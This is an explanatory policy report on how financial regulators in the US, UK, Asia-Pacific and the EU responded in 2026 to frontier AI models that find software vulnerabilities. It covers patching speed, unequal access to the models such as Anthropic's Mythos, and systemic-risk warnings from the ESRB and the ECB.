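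According to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*, 87% of the people the Federal Reserve consulted for its November financial stability report named AI as a significant risk. They were worried about AI companies' debts and a fall in share prices as well as cyber attacks. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, added that AI agents acting for ordinary customers could speed up a bank run by moving deposits quickly.

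In early December Bowman and the heads of three other regulators told a House committee that they were guarding their own systems against AI attacks. Bowman said the Federal Reserve was working closely with the industry to understand how firms used AI to find and patch flaws, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. In November the OCC had published a framework for supervising banks' use of AI. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed to the Treasury breach and doubted that the regulators took the threat seriously enough.

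By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had also separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had told the government. According to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, asked both companies to pause this research. It wanted them to continue only with small teams that coordinated with the agency.

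On 5 December the companies replied in a joint statement, which OpenAI published. They had restricted access to the findings and were withholding their methods, but they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They announced no pause, and Gulf News' *OpenAI and Anthropic uncover encryption flaws* took the statement to mean that the companies' tests were continuing.

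No public account says that financial regulators took part in the NSA's request. The NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued the government's statement of 2 December, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. The agencies found no immediate and widespread threat but urged companies to upgrade faster. They listed financial services among the critical industries but did not say which systems were affected or give banks a deadline. The NSA's separate advisory was for the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems, as Paoletto reported in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

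The Treasury had already set up a task force on 24 August to help banks replace encryption that quantum computers might break, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Unveils Post-Quantum Readiness Task Force* (2026). The task force followed a presidential order on the subject, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Announces the Quantum-Readiness Task Force*. The new encryption standards rest on different mathematics, and OpenAI and Anthropic said the weaknesses they had found do not affect those standards, so the same upgrade would protect against both quantum computers and those weaknesses.

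The upgrade is more like the Year 2000 repairs than an ordinary patch. A bank has to find every place where it uses the old encryption, replace it, and test the result with everyone it exchanges messages with. In the 1990s, however, supervisors knew the date by which banks had to finish and could set deadlines leading up to it. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish converting their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

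## The United Kingdom and Asia-Pacific in 2026: joint statements and standing taskforces

Bessent and Powell warned American bank chiefs about Mythos in a closed meeting on the day Anthropic announced it. More than five weeks later, on 15 May 2026, the Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber attacks. They wrote that the best models could already do more than a skilled human, faster and at lower cost, and that firms which had spent too little on basic security would become more exposed as the models improved.

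### The joint statement, heading by heading

The authorities grouped their advice under five headings:

- Governance and strategy: directors and senior managers should understand the risk well enough to set the firm's direction. Budgets should allow for the danger from old systems that their makers no longer support, and firms should consider whether they have suitable insurance.
- Vulnerabilities: firms should be able to sort, rank and repair flaws faster, more often and in larger numbers, using automation where it helps. They should also manage the risk that hurried repairs cause failures.
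- Third parties: firms should know which outside programs and services they use, including free open-source software. They should be ready to make many repairs at once when a supplier finds flaws.
- Protection: firms should limit access to their networks and data, and consider AI defences that work as fast as AI attacks.
- Response and recovery: firms should be able to recover quickly. For the details, the authorities referred them to a set of practices from October 2025.

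In a note at the end, the authorities explained that they intended to bring together and reinforce existing expectations, not to introduce new ones. They set no deadline, maximum repair time or penalty.

The statement could still change what firms have to do, because existing rules require British firms to plan for disruption that is "severe but plausible". In a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee on 9 July, Bailey (2026) wrote that frontier AI raises the bar for what counts as such a scenario. For example, a bank might have tested whether it could restore payments after an attack on one of its own systems. If an attack on both the bank and its main supplier in the same week is now plausible, the same rule requires a harder test.

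The law firm Baker McKenzie also read the statement this way, and told clients to expect supervisors to judge their controls against a more demanding threat. Baker McKenzie thought it unclear whether every firm should consider AI defences or only those that already use frontier AI, and advised firms to write down their reasons either way.

### The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group

The authorities pointed firms to the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), a voluntary body of firms and public authorities, for more practical advice. A Bank of England director and a director of UK Finance, the banks' trade association, co-chair the group. According to Crisanto and colleagues, it aims to include at least four wholesale banks, four retail banks, four financial market infrastructures and two insurers, mostly represented by their chief risk officers or chief operating officers.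 Its members also include the Bank, the Treasury, the FCA and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber attacks.

When Anthropic announced Mythos, CMORG already had an AI taskforce, which had published advice on the risks of generative AI a year earlier, according to FS-ISAC's *CMORG AI Taskforce Publishes AI Guidance* (2025). In May 2026 CMORG called together firms, authorities, the NCSC and the AI Security Institute to discuss the new models. It held a webinar for regulated firms on 14 May, the day before the joint statement, and published guidance in early June.

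The guidance is more specific about speed than the statement. CMORG expects that firms may have to cut repair times from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). This is the closest the British response comes to a numerical target, but the guidance is voluntary and does not specify which flaws need repair within hours.

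Repairing a flaw that fast may mean taking a service offline. Suppose a bank normally installs patches on Sunday nights, when few customers are using its app, and learns of a serious flaw on a Monday. Under the old routine, the flaw stays open for six days. The bank could instead close the app for an hour that evening, but someone has to have the authority to annoy the customers. CMORG therefore wants boards to say in advance how much disruption they will accept for the sake of a quick repair, according to Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026). It also wants firms to:

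- agree on an emergency procedure for repairs before they need one;
- use other protections, such as blocking access to a faulty program, if they cannot patch it immediately;
- plan for large numbers of patches that several connected firms have to install together;
- automate the first steps of containing an attack, with tools that fail safely if they go wrong.

### More flaws than firms can repair

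In July the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that faster repairs could cause new problems. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes a sharp rise in known software flaws. By 22 May, Mythos had found 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, and Anthropic had reported 1,596 of them to its maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times the usual number. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, listed 26 flaws in its May update, compared with fewer than five in a normal month.

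These numbers overstate the extra work for banks because software makers combine many repairs into one update, so a bank does not install 423 separate patches for Firefox. It still has to test each update against its own systems and repair the flaws in its own programs one by one.

The committee considered how the contest between attackers and defenders might develop. It thought this would depend on how much the models improve, how soon criminals get hold of them and how fast firms adapt. It described three scenarios without saying how likely each was:

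| | Attackers and defenders | Main danger to the financial system |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | Defenders find and fix flaws faster than attackers can use them | Constant patching strains firms, and some repairs cause outages |
| Middle case | Large firms adapt, but many smaller firms and suppliers do not | A failure at a shared supplier, or in energy or telecoms, disrupts many firms at once |
| Worst case | Attackers get much better models quickly, and firms adapt too slowly | The backlog of known flaws rises sharply, and attackers use the same flaws against several firms |

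Even the best case involves more patching than before, and therefore more mistakes. The CrowdStrike outage showed how much damage one faulty update can do. The Bank does not estimate how often patches fail, so its report does not show how large this risk is. Even so, a supervisor who demands only speed might cause some of the outages that the rules are meant to prevent.

The committee also asked whether firms need better ways to recover. One option is to rebuild a system on clean, isolated machines, to avoid restoring a copy that the attacker had corrupted. Another is a stand-in service that provides the minimum customers need while the main system is down. In July these were still questions for future work. The Bank and the Prudential Regulation Authority also planned a consultation on how firms manage cyber and technology risk, which UK Finance (2026) highlighted for its members. The consultation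 could lead to new requirements, which the May statement did not impose.

The FCA asked firms how they were using and preparing for the new models, and published the answers on 2 September, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). It mainly found that firms could now discover flaws faster than they could deal with them. The FCA reported that even after experts had rejected many of the models' findings, the rest put heavy pressure on the engineers who repair the flaws.

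A better model can leave a bank with more unrepaired flaws. Suppose a bank's engineers can repair 100 flaws a week, and its old tools found about that many. A new model reports 400 a week, and experts dismiss 240 of them as false or harmless. The other 160 need repair, so the backlog grows by 60 a week and reaches 600 after ten weeks. The bank could hire enough engineers to repair all 160 each week, but if one repair in 200 breaks something, it would then have a failure about every nine days instead of every two weeks.

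Firms also told the FCA that they could no longer rely on the usual severity ratings to decide what to repair first. AI models can combine several minor flaws into one serious attack. For example, one flaw might reveal the names of a bank's employees, a second might allow unlimited guesses at their passwords on a forgotten test computer, and a third might let that computer reach the payment system. Each would get a low rating, so a bank repairing flaws in order of severity would leave all three until last. Several firms now look at where a chain of flaws could lead and how much disruption it would cause. This makes better use of engineers' time, but firms must know how their systems are connected, and some do not.

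Firms that had tried the models said the choice of model mattered less than what engineers call the "harness": the tools and information the model could use, the limits on what it could do, and the people who checked its work. TLT's *Frontier AI and cyber resilience* reports that the Bank of England published an article on the subject on the same day as the FCA's review. If the firms are right, access to Mythos alone would not have helped a badly organised bank much. But the firms were describing their own experience, and the FCA did not test one model against another.

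### Small firms

The FCA wrote its review mainly for small and medium-sized firms, so that they could learn from others. Like the joint statement, it contains no new rules.

Small firms usually buy their software instead of writing it, which gives them one advantage. If a lender with 30 employees uses an online accounting service, the supplier fixes any flaw for all its customers, and the lender may never know about it. The Bank of England accepted that small firms may have simpler systems to protect, but thought many would find it particularly hard to adapt because they have fewer specialists and less money to install other companies' patches quickly. It had earlier found that the cost of cyber security can stop small firms from growing.

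The available advice does not fit small firms well. CMORG's guidance assumes that a firm has analysts watching for intruders, engineers on call and executives who can approve an emergency repair. In a small firm, one person may do all of this, with nobody to cover during holidays. CMORG has not reserved any of the places it aims to fill for small firms, although anyone can read its guidance. Bailey told the Treasury Committee that the Bank had discussed AI risks with firms too small to threaten the financial system, but did not say how many or what resulted.

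The Bank's committee thought these difficulties strengthened the case for shared defences that small firms could use without building their own. It welcomed an existing NCSC toolkit for small organisations. It also welcomed a plan by GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, for a national defence system that would use advanced AI, though the system was still only a blueprint.

Singapore's government took a similar approach to small businesses in general, many of which have no technology staff. It offers them guidance and a service that gives them access to a security chief's expertise.

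### Five responses in Asia and the Pacific

Authorities in Asia and the Pacific gave firms much the same advice as the British but organised the work differently.

| | Who took part | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | The central bank, the banks' association, three banks, the stock exchange and two payment companies | Share experience, try out AI defences and write guidance | Guidance promised |
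| Hong Kong | Four financial regulators, government departments, financial firms and cyber experts | Share news of threats and agree on responses | Findings promised by the end of 2026 |
| Japan | The financial regulator, finance ministry, central bank, other government agencies, and financial and technology firms | Reach a common understanding of the threat | The regulator and central bank sent firms a formal request |
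| India | The finance minister, bank chiefs, the central bank and other officials | Review the risks from Mythos at one meeting | Advice to banks, reported by the press |
| Australia | The prudential and securities regulators, and firms | Discuss shared risks at roundtables | A checklist for boards, after two letters to industry |

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, first called in the chief executives of major financial firms, according to an early May report, *MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* (Oh, 2026). The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told Parliament on 5 May that the government had no access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did. It described the danger as an existing systemic risk that AI had made worse.

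A taskforce began work that month, but its founders announced it only on 28 July. According to MAS and ABS (2026), the members include Singapore's three big banks (DBS, OCBC and UOB) and the companies that run the stock exchange and shared payment services. The group is wider than the known guests at the American meeting, who were all from banks. MAS was also proposing changes to its binding notices on technology risk, including how firms keep track of their computers and software, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed amendments to notices on technology risk management* (2026). The proposals respond to the spread of digital finance in general, not only to frontier AI.

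On 2 June, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the banking supervisor, sent every bank a letter titled *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026). It told banks to check whether their defences would still work against faster and larger attacks, and to prepare for attackers getting in. Banks without a separate, secure third copy of their data had to reconsider going without one. The HKMA also used the letter to announce its Task Force on AI-Driven Cyber Risks, partly because it feared that some firms would learn of developments abroad later than others. A new code of practice took effect the same day for banks designated as critical infrastructure, so part of Hong Kong's response had legal force.

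Hong Kong's securities regulator issued its own circular on the same day, aimed mainly at internet brokers and virtual asset trading platforms, The Paypers reported. According to Mondaq's *Strengthening Cybersecurity Resilience In The Age Of AI*, the regulator told firms to have a procedure for urgent patches outside the normal schedule and made senior managers ultimately responsible, especially the manager in charge of technology.

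Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said on 24 April that her ministry, the Financial Services Agency and the Bank of Japan had met industry representatives, and she called for faster patching. The public-private group that followed also included technology firms, which can repair the software that banks use. On 22 May the agency and the Bank of Japan formally asked financial firms to take short-term measures against the threat. Such a request is not a rule, but it comes from the authority that inspects the firms.

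India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, met bank chiefs on 23 April, along with officials from the Reserve Bank of India, the technology ministry and CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team. According to people who spoke to The New Indian Express, the banks were advised to be cautious, strengthen their systems, protect customer data and reassess the risks and benefits of AI. Like the American meeting, this one was secret, but it included technical officials who could answer the banks' questions about software.

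In Australia, APRA, which supervises banks and insurers, wrote to the industry on 30 April, just over three weeks after the Mythos announcement. The securities regulator, ASIC, followed on 8 May with an open letter to all the firms it licenses, calling for urgent improvements, according to Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized Issue 6 2026* (2026). The two regulators then held roundtables on risks that firms share, including common suppliers, and in August they published what they had learned, with a checklist for boards and executives.

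APRA also raised a risk that the British statement did not mention. Crisanto and colleagues report that in a speech on 24 June, an APRA member warned that a foreign government's decisions could cut firms off from an AI model they depend on. Twelve days earlier, the American export directive had cut foreign users off from Anthropic's models. APRA encouraged organisations with early access to the models to share what they learned with those that had none.

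### What a standing group can do

A minister or central banker can call a meeting within hours and get chief executives to attend. An open letter is nearly as quick and reaches far more firms. Neither requires a committee, so a standing group has to be justified by what it does after the meeting or letter.

One advantage of a standing group is that it can change its advice. By the time CMORG published its guidance, OpenAI had publicly released a model with similar abilities, and CMORG expects to revise the guidance as the technology develops. Updating the bank chiefs who attended a single meeting in April would have required another meeting.

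A standing group can also arrange things that no firm can arrange alone. Suppose a payment system and the ten banks connected to it all need to repair the same program. If each picks its own night, payments may be interrupted 11 times. If they all pick the same night and the patch is faulty, everything stops. A sensible plan might have one bank go first while the others wait a day. That bank takes a risk for the rest, and it will agree more readily if the firms have settled the order beforehand. CMORG's advice on coordinated patching is a step towards such a plan, but CMORG has not shown that its members could carry one out.

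Long-running cooperation can produce information that nobody could collect in an emergency. In March 2026, before the Mythos announcement, Hong Kong's four financial regulators finished a map of the technology and business links between more than 50 firms. HKMA's *Joint Circular on the Cross-Sectoral Cyber Mapping Exercise* (2026) reports that the map revealed no major unknown source of systemic risk. The map showed that many firms used similar network equipment and security products, a category that includes CrowdStrike's software, and that some specialist suppliers appeared repeatedly in payments and customer communications. When someone finds a flaw in one of these products, the regulators can look up which of the mapped firms use it. But the map will become outdated, and the regulators do not expect to start the next one until 2027 or 2028.

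A standing group also has weaknesses. Its members are mostly large firms, it cannot compel anyone to act, and it can make it less clear who is in charge. When the Treasury Committee asked Bailey which authority leads on cyber risk in finance, he said regulators, government and the security agencies share responsibility, with the Treasury as the lead government department. His answer describes how the British system works but leaves unclear whom Parliament should hold responsible if firms patch too slowly.

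### Whether firms now repair flaws faster

There is little evidence that firms are repairing flaws as fast as they are discovered. Mozilla's record month shows that a software maker can fix far more flaws than before, but a bank is protected only once it installs the fixes. The FCA's review suggests that repair was still falling behind discovery in the summer of 2026. However, the review gives no repair times, and firms that had just begun to use the new models would naturally have found a backlog. Crisanto and colleagues cite a low repair rate for critical flaws, but that figure is for 2025 and covers all industries, so it can serve only as a starting point.

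More than 100 banks in Hong Kong submitted assessments of their defences in 2026. Nearly 80% had maintained or improved them, and the rest were correcting weaknesses, according to The Standard's *HKMA says it receives 18 reports on cybersecurity incidents this year*. Forty-four banks had the secure third copy of their data. The HKMA had so far received no reports that year of a successful break-in to a bank's own systems, but it had received 18 of leaked customer data, all involving outside suppliers. These results are mildly reassuring about the banks but worrying about their suppliers. They do not measure speed, and a bank that only maintained its defences may be less safe than before because the threat is growing.

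The HKMA was also testing selected banks' ability to recover from a real intrusion, which should provide better evidence than a written assessment. The most useful measure of repairs would be the number of days between a patch's release and its installation, before and after April 2026. CMORG already advises firms to report their exposure and the results of their repairs internally. Bailey told the committee that he could not disclose individual firms' preparations, but an average across firms would not identify any of them. In 1999 the FDIC published how many banks received each Year 2000 rating without naming the banks.

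## The European Union in 2026: unequal access to the models and a systemic risk warning

From April 2026, JPMorgan Chase could use Mythos to search for flaws in its own software, but most of its competitors in the euro area could not. In late May, the ECB called those competitors to a meeting to tell them to repair their systems faster, even without access to Mythos.

### The meeting of 26 May

On 26 May, 11 days after the British authorities published their joint statement, the ECB called a meeting with banks at short notice about a single subject. It often holds scheduled meetings with banks but rarely calls one like this. At the time it directly supervised about 111 large banks, including the euro-area subsidiaries of Wall Street banks. Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of its supervisory board, told the Financial Times in an interview carried by The Irish Times that he wanted to hear how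 banks judged the danger and to let them compare experiences.

His main demand was that banks act faster. The ECB had been raising the same weaknesses with them for years, but he said they now had to go from "andante" to "presto". He explained that when a big software company releases a patch, it may now take 30 minutes instead of weeks to work out which flaw the patch repairs. Banks therefore had to install patches much faster than was normal in the industry.

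Elderson called it "unfortunate" that European banks had no access to Mythos, but he did not accept this as an excuse for waiting. He hoped the American banks at the meeting would share what they had learned from testing the model. Some of those lessons would be useful to any bank, such as how many engineers it takes to check the model's findings. But knowing about a flaw that JPMorgan Chase found in its in-house software would not help a German bank that runs different software.

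### How access opened, closed and partly reopened

At first about 50 organisations, mostly American, could use Mythos. In late May, after lobbying from the EU, Anthropic offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). When Anthropic enlarged Project Glasswing in early June, Euroclear confirmed that it would get access, according to Nieuws.nl's *Euroclear krijgt toegang tot AI-model Mythos van Anthropic* (2026). Euroclear is a Belgian company that settles securities trades for other firms, so better defences there protect more of the financial system than they would at a typical bank. Some EU countries still had no organisation with access.

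After the American export directive of 12 June, Anthropic told ENISA that it could no longer join the project, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*. Some American security companies kept their access to the preview version. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* reported that the directive did not appear to specify which members could stay, which left Anthropic to decide case by case.

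*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the public model, Fable 5, became available worldwide again when the United States lifted the restrictions at the end of June. Mythos 5 went only to American organisations at first. Anthropic said it would coordinate with the government before extending access to foreign partners, according to *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (MLex, 2026). By mid-July the company had begun offering Mythos 5 outside the United States, according to *UK banks face cybersecurity risks amid restricted access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (Cyprus Mail, 2026).

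ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, more than three months after the first offer. It was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Britain's AI Security Institute did not get it either.

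ENISA's access helps banks only indirectly, because it does not let them search their own code.

### Why repairs fall behind

The ESRB analysed the danger to the financial system in a July report. In the past, finding a serious flaw took skilled people a long time, so banks heard of relatively few. They could assess each one, repair the worst and leave the rest for later. Frontier models find far more flaws, and assessing them all can itself become a bottleneck.

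Banks also have less time to install patches. Researchers who discover a serious flaw often give the software maker up to 90 days to prepare a patch before they publish their findings. Attackers then used to need days or weeks to turn the flaw into a working attack, which gave banks time to test and install the patch. The new models can build such an attack in minutes or hours. The patch also helps attackers, because it shows which part of the program was faulty. The ESRB warned of "unpatchable time windows", in which a bank cannot install a patch before someone can exploit the flaw.

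A bank in this position can hurry the repair and risk an outage, or take longer and stay exposed to a flaw that attackers know about. It faces a similar choice when it detects a possible intruder. Software that automatically isolates the affected system may stop payments because of a false alarm, but waiting for a person to check gives a real intruder more time.

Shared software can turn these separate problems into one. Banks that run the same program share its flaws and, as in the CrowdStrike outage, its faulty updates. The ESRB pointed out that financial stability has depended on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping. The registers of technology suppliers that firms keep under DORA show supervisors some of the software that firms share. But the registers may miss free components inside other products, and some firms do not have to keep one.

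### A repair cycle of weeks and an attack within hours

Suppose a bank takes three weeks to test and install each patch, and attackers used to need two weeks after a patch came out to exploit the flaw. So the bank was exposed for one week per flaw. With 20 serious flaws a year, that made 140 "flaw-days", where a flaw-day is one flaw open to attack for one day. Now suppose attackers need only six hours and there are 60 serious flaws a year.

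| | Before | Now, with the old routine | Now, with faster repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws a year | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Time until attackers can use a flaw | 14 days | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Time until the bank installs the patch | 21 days | 21 days | 62 hours |
| Exposure per flaw | 7 days | 20 days 18 hours | 56 hours |
| Flaw-days a year | 140 | 1,245 | 140 |

If the bank keeps its old routine, its exposure is about nine times as high as before. On an average day it has more than three flaws open to attack, whereas it used to have none on most days. To get back to 140 flaw-days, it has to install every patch within 62 hours. To avoid exposure altogether, it would have to install each one within six hours, which leaves little time for testing.

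Either change alone would be less harmful than both together. Tripling the number of flaws while keeping the two-week delay before attacks would produce 420 flaw-days, and cutting the delay to six hours without adding flaws would produce 415.

The numbers are invented, and a flaw-day does not necessarily lead to an attack, because an attacker still has to choose this bank, reach the faulty program and get past other defences. The bank can also reduce its exposure by blocking access to the program until it has tested the patch.

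### Three hypothetical scenarios

The ESRB ended its report with three scenarios, and said that it was not implying that any of them was likely.

In the first, criminals use AI to steal from small banks, investment firms and cryptocurrency companies. Most of the banks lose little, but one fails, and several cryptocurrency companies suffer catastrophic damage. Customers of other small banks move their money to large ones in case theirs is next. Rating agencies then downgrade small banks, which raises their borrowing costs.

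In the second scenario, foreign intelligence services gain hidden access to most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months. Payments continue as normal and the central banks believe they are safe. Over several years, though, European banks lose business to foreign competitors that know their plans.

In the third, a hostile state attacks several payment and settlement systems at once and spreads false information to frighten the public. It also leaks its AI model so that criminals will join in. The backup systems cannot cope, and the financial system suffers severe and lasting damage.

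Only the third scenario is a systemic crisis in the usual sense, and it requires an attacker who wants to cause one, whereas the first requires only criminals who want money, who are much more common. In all three scenarios, the European defenders do not have the models. The ESRB does not describe what would happen if they did, so the scenarios cannot show how much the defenders would benefit from better access.

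### The warning and the replies

The ESRB's board rated systemic cyber risk as "elevated" in March and "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The board adopted a formal warning on 25 June and published it on 7 July.

The ESRB's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) is "of a general nature" and has no list of addressees. The ESRB wanted operators of payment and settlement systems to review their defences thoroughly, and supervisors to make sure bank boards were committed to dealing with the risk. It also called for measures to give the EU and its member countries timely access to new models. It argued that the EU's single market in finance would fragment if only some countries or types of firm had access.

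Unlike an ESRB recommendation, a general warning does not require anyone to respond. The ESRB promised to reassess the risk every quarter.

The three European supervisory authorities replied the same day. ESMA's *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks* (2026) reports that they agreed with the warning, urged firms to adapt their defences and asked national supervisors to take the new models into account. They were also asking the technology suppliers they oversee how those suppliers were responding. The European Commission also published a paper on the threat, according to Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026).

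This support was unsurprising, because the ESRB's members include the three authorities, the ECB, the Commission and national supervisors, which were largely endorsing their own warning. The ESRB also considered it essential to involve AI developers, software companies and the people who maintain free software, but it has no power over them.

### The ECB's letter

The ECB could be more demanding, because it supervises the largest banks directly. On the day the warning appeared, Buch (2026), in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, wrote to their chief executives. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, told each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October, with specific measures, the resources for them, the people responsible and a timetable. The plans had to cover:

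- faster repair of large numbers of flaws, starting with systems that are connected to the internet;
- better detection of intruders, with AI tools where suitable;
- checks on whether suppliers were ready for more frequent patches;
- replacement or extra protection of old systems that their makers no longer support;
- crisis plans and recovery, including exercises for fast attacks on many systems at once.

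Buch also told banks to promptly address relevant weaknesses that supervisors had already found, including those from the 2024 cyber stress test. She set no maximum time for installing a patch. Each bank's supervisors would monitor its progress, and the ECB would compare the plans and tell banks what it had learned. She referred banks to further guidance, including the British joint statement and CMORG's advice.

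To give banks more time for this work, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on information technology from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to some inspections. The Joint Year 2000 Council had asked regulators for similar restraint in 1999.

The deadline also applied to the euro-area subsidiaries of JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley, as Pape pointed out in *ECB tells banks*. The American banks best placed to help others thus had to produce their own plans. Smaller European banks, which national supervisors oversee, did not receive the letter. Lawyers expected those supervisors to make similar demands, according to Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (2026).

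CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences* described the ECB's approach as more prescriptive than that of other major central banks. Bailey called the ECB's warning "sensible" but said the Bank of England's approach was "not about issuing edicts". However, the ECB's deadline was for writing a plan, so a bank could meet it without repairing anything.

The ECB's latest annual review found weaknesses in cyber security and information technology at 92% of banks, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores, according to Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*. A weakness may be minor, so the 92% figure does not show how many banks an attacker could break into. The poor scores are stronger evidence of serious problems. Walker reported the results less than three weeks after the plans were due, so they provide little evidence of whether the plans are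 working.

### Access as a risk to stability

European officials worried that banks without access to the best models would be slower to find their own flaws. The ESRB feared that the weakest firms could endanger the rest, and that if Europe seemed poorly defended, investors might demand higher interest rates from its banks or take their business elsewhere.

The other worry was that banks would get access to the models, come to depend on it and then lose it. Christine Lagarde, who heads both the ECB and the ESRB, raised this in a speech on 1 October. *EZB/Lagarde* (Bentzien, 2026) reports that she asked her audience to imagine almost every financial firm using a few models to adjust its trading or find flaws in its systems. Losing access, she said, could then be a massive threat to financial stability. She acknowledged that the cut-off in June had caused no visible disruption, but said the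 AI revolution was only beginning.

The loss of access in June was a weak test of how much damage a cut-off could do, because few European firms had access to the models. A cut-off would do more damage if banks had already replaced the engineers and older tools that could do the same work.

The remedies for these two worries partly conflict. If ENISA and European banks get more access to American models, they can find more flaws now, but they will have more to lose if the US government later withdraws that access. Lagarde wanted Europe to develop its own AI so that others could not cut off its access to essential tools. That will take a long time. According to *Lagarde* (Stan, 2026), the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing power for AI and Europe 5%. The ESRB named only one prominent developer based in the EU, the French company Mistral.

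In the meantime, banks could reduce the risk by making sure they can switch between models from different developers. This would help if one company had an outage or withdrew its model, but not if the United States restricted all its developers at once. The ESRB thought governments might one day control exports of these models as they once controlled encryption.

Lack of access to Mythos may also have mattered less than the negotiations suggested. OpenAI had publicly released a model with similar abilities in April, and British firms told the FCA that how they organised the work mattered more than which model they used.

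### Whether defenders will catch up

The ESRB expects attackers to gain more from the new models in the short to medium term and defenders to gain more in the long term. The advantage could shift this way if, for example, a program has 100 hidden flaws, a new model can find 80 of them, and the program's maker repairs ten of those a month. For eight months, an attacker with the same model can find unrepaired flaws. After that, only 20 flaws are left, and the model cannot find them. If a better model later finds 15 of those, the maker needs only six weeks to repair them.

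The case that attackers have a short-term advantage is fairly strong. An attacker needs only one way in and does not care if the attack breaks something, while a bank has to keep its services running, wait for its suppliers and test each repair. The backlog of repairs that the FCA found at British firms supports this view.

However, the ESRB used data only up to 1 June and admitted that there was little evidence yet of how the models performed in the real world. Its board met again on 26 November and ranked cyber risk as the most important systemic threat, according to Debater's *ESRB*. It noted serious cyber thefts inside and outside the EU but found that the financial system had been resilient. That is mildly encouraging, although the system would also have looked resilient if an intruder were hiding in it, as in the second scenario.

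For the long term, the ESRB relies mainly on the argument that earlier technological shifts helped defenders more than attackers, which is a weak basis for a forecast. A better reason to expect defenders to benefit is that software makers can search their programs for flaws before release, while attackers have to wait until afterwards. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reported in September that software makers were issuing visibly more patches.

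Each of those patches also shows attackers where the flaw was, so a bank that installs patches slowly may become less safe as its suppliers get better at patching. New code brings new flaws, and some banks still use old programs that may no longer get repairs. The ESRB expects the defensive benefits to arrive gradually "over the next few years", and it has not estimated how much damage attackers could do before then. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reports that by early December European authorities were facing calls for "quick and dirty" answers, and for action against big technology companies that were poor at patching.

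## The Financial Stability Board, the IMF and the G20 in 2026

The ECB could tell euro-area banks to write plans, but it could not decide when an American company released a model or who could use it. Other authorities outside the United States had the same problem. They first discussed it together in mid-April 2026 at the IMF and World Bank spring meetings in Washington, a week after Bessent and Powell had warned the American banks.

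### The spring meetings and the IMF's warning

The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* reported that Mythos dominated the discussions. Officials had expected to talk about other things. According to Mondo Visione's *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026), Bailey, as chair of the FSB, had written to the G20 that month about three areas to watch: government bonds, asset prices and private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks.

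Some officials wanted a coordinated response, but they knew very different amounts about the model. The heads of Morgan Stanley and BNY said their banks were already testing it. Executives at a big bank and a large financial infrastructure company in Europe had not been able to test it, and the bank executive said it was too early to know how serious the threat was. Lagarde said that no framework existed for governing such models. Bailey worried that governments might miss the target or distort the technology if they wrote rules too early, and that things could get out of control if they waited too long.

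On 7 May 2026, the IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* described cyber risk as a "potential macro-financial shock", meaning one that could disrupt the financial system and hurt the wider economy. IMF staff were mainly worried about software that many banks share, because an AI model that finds a flaw in it may give an attacker a way into all of them. Attacks on several banks at once could disrupt payments, confidence and funding.

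The IMF thought two things were limiting the danger. Few people had access to the most capable models, and banks' specialised software, which is usually secret, is harder for attackers to study than open-source programs. The IMF expected both protections to erode quickly. The first was already weak, because two weeks earlier OpenAI had publicly released GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos in some tests.

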